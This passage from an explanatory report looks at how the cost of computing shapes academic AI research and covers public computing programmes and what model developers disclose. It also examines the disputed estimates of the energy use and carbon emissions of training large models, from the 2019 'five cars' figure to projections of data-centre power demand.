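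Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on academic hardware by timing a few training steps and extrapolating to a full run. Their main example is Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With default software settings, four A100s would need 41 days. With the best settings, they would need 18 days and less than 40 percent of the original GPU time. The savings come from compiling code for the specific chip and using memory better, for instance by dividing the model's stored numbers among the chips instead of keeping a full copy on each.

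The estimated training times, in days, are:

| Model | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 31 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 69 |

A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, so a reasonably well-funded group could train a billion-parameter model from scratch. A seven-billion-parameter model would occupy the same machine for nearly half a year, leaving little time to correct mistakes or compare versions. Even at full rated speed, four A100s perform only about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days, and training Grok 4 took at least 250,000 times as many.

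### Influential research without large clusters

Academics still write most of the papers on foundation models, which are large models that other people adapt to many uses, even though academics can't afford to train such models. Hao and colleagues collected 6,517 conference papers on foundation models. Of these, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Google and Microsoft each published more of the papers than any single university.

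They can do this because most of the work starts from a model somebody else trained. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pre-training, while 36 percent were about adapting a trained model and 49 percent about running one. The most popular models were Meta's Llama family, which researchers can download. They can then continue training a downloaded model on a small dataset (fine-tuning) or study how it works internally (interpretability). They can do much less of this with a closed model, which they can reach only through a company's servers.

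The shift towards company models began before Llama. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that studied Google's open language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Better methods have also helped smaller developers. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to more careful selection of training data.

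Papers that used more computing power were only slightly more influential, at least as measured by citations. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by the computing power they reported. The top fifth accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the total computing power, but received only 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. A paper in the top fifth had a 14.5 percent chance of being among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent for other papers. After controlling for year, conference and topic, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank.

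Hao and colleagues also found that computing power was correlated with citations. The studies differ on the details. Hao and colleagues found a stronger link with total speed than with the number of chips, while Chen and colleagues found that the number of chips was a more consistent predictor than having a newer generation of chips. Neither result shows that hardware causes citations, because well-equipped groups also tend to have more prestige and staff.

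These studies can't count the experiments that academics never tried. Two thirds of Khandelwal's respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. Chen and colleagues could include only the 39 percent of papers that named both the type and number of GPUs. Citations of conference papers also miss much of industry's influence, since a company can change the field by releasing a product without publishing a paper.

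Cost does seem to affect which topics academics choose. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words related to computing in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in such words was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers written by academics alone, and a 2.8 percent fall in that share within language modelling. The measure is crude because the word list includes "size", "memory" and "costs", which also appear in papers on cheap experiments. Still, the result is consistent with academics moving to topics where they need less computing or can use a company's model.

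Universities could still do influential research, contrary to the prediction, but they lost some of their freedom to choose what to work on.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by paying for shared computing. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models from public centres and companies. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects and worked with over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Britain set up its own AI Research Resource with similar aims.

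The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). However, earlier attempts to establish NAIRR in law failed. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, returned to the Senate in 2026 with bipartisan support, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

Most new funding for these programmes does not buy chips. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch 2026, for the supercomputer center). The money covers management and coordination but not research or equipment, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, and acknowledged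 that access to AI infrastructure "remains highly uneven". NSF pays for the hubs' coordination and training, but their partners have to find the computers themselves (CC Daily, *NSF launches $100M AI hub program*, 2026). Full proposals were not due until November.

Switzerland has a more direct approach. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Swiss AI Initiative would soon provide 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. At 40 percent utilisation, these chips could repeat GPT-3's training run in about a day. But xAI's Colossus had 20 times as many chips by March 2025, and Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would occupy the whole Swiss facility for nearly three years. Public programmes on this scale can support many research projects, but they can't put universities back at the frontier.

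Shared facilities also don't automatically reach the universities with the fewest resources. Researchers at R1 universities (the official category for those that do the most research) made up about 71 percent of users of US national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026).

### Checking what companies claim

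Academics can test a model's behaviour without training it. Merali, for example, needed only access to the models and money to pay the participants for his experiment with translators. As prices fall, such tests become cheaper.

It is much harder to check why a model works or what went into it. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, researchers attributed much of its success to its training objective. Khandelwal and colleagues note that controlled experiments later showed the objective's role had been exaggerated, but those experiments came about three years after CLIP. Academic groups can't run such comparisons at full scale for the largest models.

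Secrecy is a separate obstacle that more computing would not remove. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. According to a Fudan University analysis of the Stanford report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

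Even when companies published more than they do now, they were less open than academic teams. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time, and the study's statistical model implies a rate of about 49 percent for teams made up entirely of company researchers. The sample is small and the estimate imprecise (p = 0.035), but the difference is in the same direction as in the more recent figures.

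The prediction about scrutiny was therefore partly right. Academics can still find many of a model's faults from the outside, but they often can't verify a developer's account of how it trained the model, and high costs are only one reason.

The tools that kept academics in the field also make them dependent on the companies they study. A company can stop releasing its models, change a closed model during an experiment, or withdraw free access. Besiroglu and colleagues add that companies can steer research by choosing what to release, since academics tend to study the models available to them. Even NAIRR relies on partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. But government is still the main source of money. Among the roughly 1,000 papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 85 percent had government funding and 29 percent had corporate funding (some had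 both).

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics, particularly those with tenure, are well placed to criticise companies because they don't work for those companies. They mention a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, over which Google reportedly dismissed one of its researchers. An academic who relies on a company's computing credits has more protection than an employee, but could still lose the credits by publishing an unwelcome result. It is not known how often this changes what academics publish.

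Besiroglu and colleagues suggest independent audits and agreed rules for giving outside researchers access to closed models. The rules would help most if they stopped companies from choosing their own critics or cutting off access after a bad result. Researchers could then run tests on public computers, but they would still need either the developer's permission to inspect the model or a law requiring the developer to allow it.

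## Disputes over energy and carbon estimates

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check how much electricity a model's training used and how much carbon it emitted. The best-known early estimate, which more than a thousand papers cite, was nearly 90 times too high, according to the company that did the computing. But within about a year, training the largest language model had emitted more carbon than that estimate.

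### From watts to tonnes of carbon

An estimate of training emissions takes two steps:

energy = hours × number of chips × power per chip × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server's memory, fans and network links. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures overhead as the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other losses add 50% to the energy the computers use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), with methane and other gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

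*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* estimates the emissions from training the large version of the Transformer, which took 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. The whole machine drew 1,515 watts, so it used 127 kWh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.58, the global average in 2018, gives 201 kWh. US electricity produced an average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh, so the run emitted 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms. That is about a tenth of one passenger's share of the emissions from a flight between New York and San Francisco.

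Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, repeated the calculation with power measurements from Google. They also estimated how much the result depends on the chips, the building and the electricity supply:

| Model and chips | Data centre | Energy | Emissions | Emissions after clean-energy purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 8 P100s | US average | 316 kWh | 136 kg | 136 kg |
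| Transformer, 8 P100s | Google, Iowa | 221 kWh | 106 kg | 18 kg |
| Transformer, 8 TPU v2s | Google, Iowa | 40 kWh | 19 kg | 3.2 kg |
| Evolved Transformer, 8 TPU v2s | Google, Iowa | 30 kWh | 14 kg | 2.4 kg |

The figure in the first row is more than 50 percent higher than the 2019 estimate for the same model, mainly because the servers drew more power than the 2019 study had assumed. That study's estimate for an ordinary training run was therefore too low, even though the study became famous for overestimating.

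Emissions fall 57-fold from the first row to the last, but a factor of about six comes from crediting Google with the wind power it buys. Iowa's grid was slightly dirtier than the US average. Google counts only clean electricity bought on the same grid for the same hour. The usual accounting rules are less strict and let a company offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with one generated in Montana in November. Under those rules, a company can report zero net emissions for a year in which its data centres often ran on fossil fuels.

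### How one search became "five cars"

In a 2019 study, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts estimated the carbon emissions from training language models, partly from short test runs. They ran four models for at most a day each, nearly all on a single graphics chip, and recorded the power that the chips and processors drew. They took the full training times and the hardware from the original papers, and used averages for data-centre overhead and carbon intensity. They gave no carbon figures for models trained on Google's TPUs, because Google had not published how much power those chips used.

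The researchers also had complete records for one of their own projects, a model that analyses sentence structure. Over 172 days, they ran 4,789 training jobs, totalling 27 years of computing on one chip. Training the final model once emitted about 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, while the whole project emitted about 78,000. This was probably the study's most useful finding, because it came from actual logs and included emissions from developing the model, which published papers almost never mention.

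The famous five-car figure came from a different calculation, for the neural architecture search that Google researchers used to find the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a program trains thousands of candidate networks and keeps the best designs. The Google paper reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum assumed that each step took as long as a step of the large Transformer on eight P100s, which gave 274,120 hours, or 31 years. The same formula then gave 656,000 kWh and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. An average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including its manufacture and fuel, so the estimate for the search equaled the lifetime emissions of about five cars.

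The 2019 study labelled this number as the emissions from a search and listed ordinary training of the same kind of model at 192 pounds, over 3,000 times less. Many readers missed the distinction. The newsletter article *AI's Steep Energy Cost* began by reporting that training the latest language models could produce as much carbon as five cars, though it connected the figure to the search further down.

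### Google's correction

According to Patterson and colleagues, who include everyone who had worked on the original search, its actual emissions were 3.2 tonnes. The overestimate had these sources:

| What the 2019 estimate assumed | What Google did | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The search trained large networks | It trained a smaller version | 2.3-fold |
| Each step processed a full batch of examples | Each batch was one eighth the size | 8-fold |
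| P100 chips | TPU v2 chips, which did more per watt | 3.3-fold |
| Average data-centre overhead (1.58) | A PUE of 1.10 | 1.4-fold |
| Average US electricity | Georgia electricity, about as carbon-intensive | none |

The first two rows multiply to 18.7 and the rest to almost 5, for a combined factor of 88. The larger error was a misunderstanding of the task. To save time and money, the Google researchers had compared candidates on a small "proxy" task and scaled up only the winners.

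The 2019 study gave two figures for the same search that were hard to reconcile: 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or about 2.2 million chip-hours, and 32,623 hours on one TPU. The P100 figure is 67 times as many chip-hours, although a TPU v2 ran the Transformer only about four times as fast as a P100.

Strubell replied on Twitter that Google's estimates were "technically more correct", but primarily because Google had used proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. The carbon intensity turned out to make no difference, but outsiders could not have known how much power a TPU drew, so the defence is fair for the fivefold part of the error. It doesn't explain the 18.7-fold part, because the details of the proxy task were in the published paper, although Patterson and colleagues conceded that they were scattered over several subsections and hard to piece together.

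The confusion between searching and training led to much larger errors in later papers. Some reported that training an Evolved Transformer took more than two million chip-hours and emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training the medium version actually took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about 120,000 times less than reported. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* repeats both corrections.

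A search for a better model design can also save more carbon dioxide than it emits. Google avoided an estimated 48.5 tonnes of emissions by using the Evolved Transformer design to train a chatbot called Meena, 15 times what the search for that design had emitted.

Large training runs can still emit a lot of carbon. In the same 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost as much as ten cars emit over their lifetimes. They used OpenAI's measurements of chip power and the average carbon intensity of US electricity. The five-car figure was about 90 times too high for the search it described, but only about half of what the largest language model, GPT-3, emitted in training a year later.

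### The carbon figures in the 2020 and 2022 projections

The mistaken estimate mattered to the cost argument because the 2020 study took its dollar and carbon conversions from the same 2019 source. Patterson and colleagues therefore distrusted the comparison with a month of New York City's emissions.

The conversion from operations to emissions seems to have been sound. The first edition's figures for a 5 percent ImageNet error, 10²⁸ operations and 10¹⁰ pounds of carbon dioxide, imply about 10¹⁸ operations per pound. Training GPT-3 emitted about four times as much carbon dioxide per operation, but the projections are rounded to powers of ten, so this difference means little. The 88-fold error was in the estimate of how much computing one search had used, which does not affect emissions per operation.

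Patterson and colleagues also raise a better objection, that the projections overstate later emissions and costs because they assumed the hardware and methods of 2020.

For the 2022 edition, Thompson and colleagues rechecked cloud prices and replaced the carbon conversion with an average of newer estimates. The result still rounded to 10¹⁸ operations per pound of emissions. But the projected emissions for a 5 percent error fell 100-fold, to 10⁸ pounds (about 45,000 tonnes), because the new fitted curve required 100 times fewer operations. By the first edition's comparison, New York emits that much in about seven hours.

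The 2022 edition, published over a year after Google's correction, still gives the Evolved Transformer as an "extreme example" of a system that used more than two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. In a footnote, Thompson and colleagues respond to the objection that search costs don't belong in training costs because a search makes the model cheaper to run later. They agree that it does, but say the search is still part of the initial cost of training. That is reasonable for a study of what new records cost, because whoever sets the record has to pay for the search. Their reply does not address the other objection, that the search used far fewer than two million GPU-hours.

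### The forecast of a plateau

Patterson and colleagues disputed the projections of rising emissions, predicting in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade. The prediction depended on the whole field using efficient model designs, chips built for machine learning, cloud data centres with little overhead, and locations with clean electricity.

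"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" (2022) gave three main pieces of evidence. By 2021, Google could match the original 2017 Transformer with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon. Google's language model GLaM had outperformed GPT-3 while emitting a fourteenth as much carbon in training. In one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, machine learning accounted for 10 to 15 percent of Google's energy use, which the paper took as a sign that machine learning's energy consumption was not soaring.

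The first piece of evidence concerns only a fixed target, not the larger models that developers go on to train. The third shows that machine learning's share of Google's energy use was stable, but the total rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020. If the share did stay constant, machine learning's energy use rose by about a quarter in a year. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Strubell said that the paper did not really support its title and called it a public-relations exercise for Google. Strubell is right about the evidence, because the paper does not estimate how fast the field's demand for training would grow.

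*Counting Carbon* (2023) offers some support for the optimists. In its sample of 95 models over nine years, emissions did not rise consistently within each task, and emissions from translation models had fallen since peaking in 2019. The sample may not represent the field, and it ends before the largest language models appeared.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) provide the most direct test in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*. They estimated training energy for 234 models in Epoch AI's database. For 131 models, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time to get chip-hours. For the rest, they estimated chip-hours from the training compute, assuming 27 percent utilisation. Energy use and emissions both rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025.

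The estimate for GPT-4 is 32.8 gigawatt-hours and about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, including 3,300 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware. Single estimates like this one can be far off, since OpenAI has not published the details. For BLOOM, the French-backed language model, the same method gives 220 tonnes, compared with a published 50 to 80, because it assumes the wrong location and electricity supply. But errors of that size can't produce a trend in which emissions grow by orders of magnitude.

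Efficiency and total energy use can rise together. Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3 but only about 25 times as much energy, so the energy per operation fell by almost two thirds. Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on H100 chips. At Nvidia's rating of 700 watts per chip, that comes to roughly 170 GWh for the chips alone, five times the estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

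Morand and colleagues also tested whether cleaner electricity could have stopped the rise in emissions. Emissions still grew when they assumed that the carbon intensity of every model's electricity fell by 25 percent a year from 2019. At that pace, average US electricity would match the world's cleanest grids, at about 20 grams per kWh, in 11 years, leaving little room for further reductions.

They attribute the growth partly to a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains encourage developers to train larger models. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the growth itself. Models trained on more efficient chips did use more energy, but newer models have both better chips and bigger budgets, so the correlation doesn't show that better chips caused the higher energy use. Their measure of software efficiency, operations per parameter, is also misleading because it makes Chinchilla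 look four times less efficient than Gopher, a larger model that Chinchilla outperformed.

The forecast of a plateau looks wrong so far. The energy used by the leading developers' largest training runs kept rising even as they moved to specialised chips and efficient cloud data centres. The forecast's defenders could say that the field never fully adopted the four practices, especially the choice of clean locations.

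### Training, inference and all data centres

Training is only part of AI's electricity use. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computing was inference. Spending more energy on training can therefore reduce total energy use if it makes inference more efficient. If training accounts for 10 percent of a model's energy use and inference for 90 percent, doubling the training energy to cut inference energy by 20 percent reduces the total by 8 percent.

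In 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. The same year Mistral, a French developer, reported 1.14 grams for an answer of 400 tokens, about a page. The two emissions figures differ 38-fold but are not comparable, because Google's takes account of its clean-energy purchases and its median answer may well be shorter than a page. Mistral also reported total emissions of 20,400 tonnes for its Large 2 model up to January 2025, more than the estimate for training GPT-4.

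At Google's median figure for electricity per prompt, about 137 billion prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-4 did. A service that answered a billion prompts a day would reach that total in four and a half months. The median also doesn't reflect the heaviest use, since a coding job can take thousands of times as many tokens as a single question.

Data centres use much more electricity than AI does, because they also run websites, video services and company databases. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030, which implies growth of nearly 15 percent a year.

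The number of AI chips gives a rough estimate of AI's share of data centre electricity use. If the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million H100s at 700 watts each, running them continuously for a year would use about 100 TWh, a quarter of the 2024 total for all data centres. Newer chips use less energy for the same work, but the rest of the server and the cooling add to the total, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

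Training still emits little carbon compared with other sources. Training GPT-4 emitted an estimated 15,000 tonnes, less than 0.002 percent of the 940 million tonnes that aviation emitted in 2018. Individual training runs have not been the environmental disaster that some feared, but the growth in their combined emissions is a better reason for concern.

According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), computation in data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent, to 205 TWh. Computation therefore grew by about 26 percent a year, and efficiency improved by about 25 percent a year, which almost offset that growth. Nvidia's AI chips have recently become about 30 percent more energy-efficient each year. If the stock of AI computing triples each year, as in Epoch AI's calculation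 about the laboratories' share, its electricity use would still more than double annually with efficiency gains of that size.

### Power supply as a limit

Energy made up 9 percent of the amortised cost of frontier training runs, so doubling its price would make a run only 9 percent more expensive. Developers can easily outbid most other customers for power, but a lack of power stations and grid connections, which take years to build, can stop them.

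The plans of 2025 and 2026 are very large compared with existing supply. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.8 TWh a year. The 20 gigawatts that Anthropic's partners hope to finance by 2028 would use about 175 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2018. Wiesner and colleagues quote Altman's goal of building a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. The infrastructure it produced in one year would use about 460 TWh annually, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024.

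Companies have partly avoided the wait for grid power by generating their own electricity. xAI said it had built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, and the site reportedly gets most of its power from methane gas turbines, many of which apparently lack full permits. Wiesner and colleagues expect many other new AI supercomputers to rely mainly on gas or coal. Morand and colleagues say that demand from data centres may keep old fossil-fuel plants open. A shortage of clean power can therefore raise emissions without slowing AI much.

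In 2026, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was also holding back the supply of chips, so power was not the only limit on growth. If developers run out of power, they can still increase their computing by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. At recent rates of efficiency improvement, this would add about 30 percent more computing a year, compared with the four- to fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute.

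### Whether efficiency can contain demand

Wiesner and colleagues argue that better efficiency will not stabilise AI's energy use as it did for earlier kinds of computing. Demand for video and web search eventually levelled off because people have only so many hours in a day. But reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer, and developers can keep improving them through reinforcement learning without more human-written text. Efficiency gains would therefore go into longer reasoning and wider use, which the paper argues would probably use up even a tenfold improvement in hardware and a thousandfold improvement in software.

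They also argue that efficiency gains are approaching physical limits. This is convincing for data-centre overhead, where the best PUE has levelled off at about 1.1 and removing the remaining overhead would save only 9 percent of a data centre's energy. It is less convincing for chips, whose energy per operation fell by about two thirds between Nvidia's A100 and B200.

The claim that demand has no limit is the weakest part of the argument. When efficiency doubles, energy use rises only if people more than double their use of computation. Wiesner and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure it. A customer who already gets the right answer has no reason to pay for longer reasoning, and Patterson and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that "everything has a budget". But so far the market has behaved more as Wiesner and colleagues expect. Total spending rose steeply even as prices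 for a fixed level of capability fell, though customers were partly paying for new capabilities.

Wiesner and colleagues propose limiting the energy available to AI data centres, or taxing the environmental damage so that companies run the most energy-hungry applications only when the benefits justify it. A cap would fix total energy use, which a tax would leave uncertain because companies could choose to pay it. Developers would still have a reason to improve efficiency under a cap, since that would be their only way to get more computing from the same energy supply.
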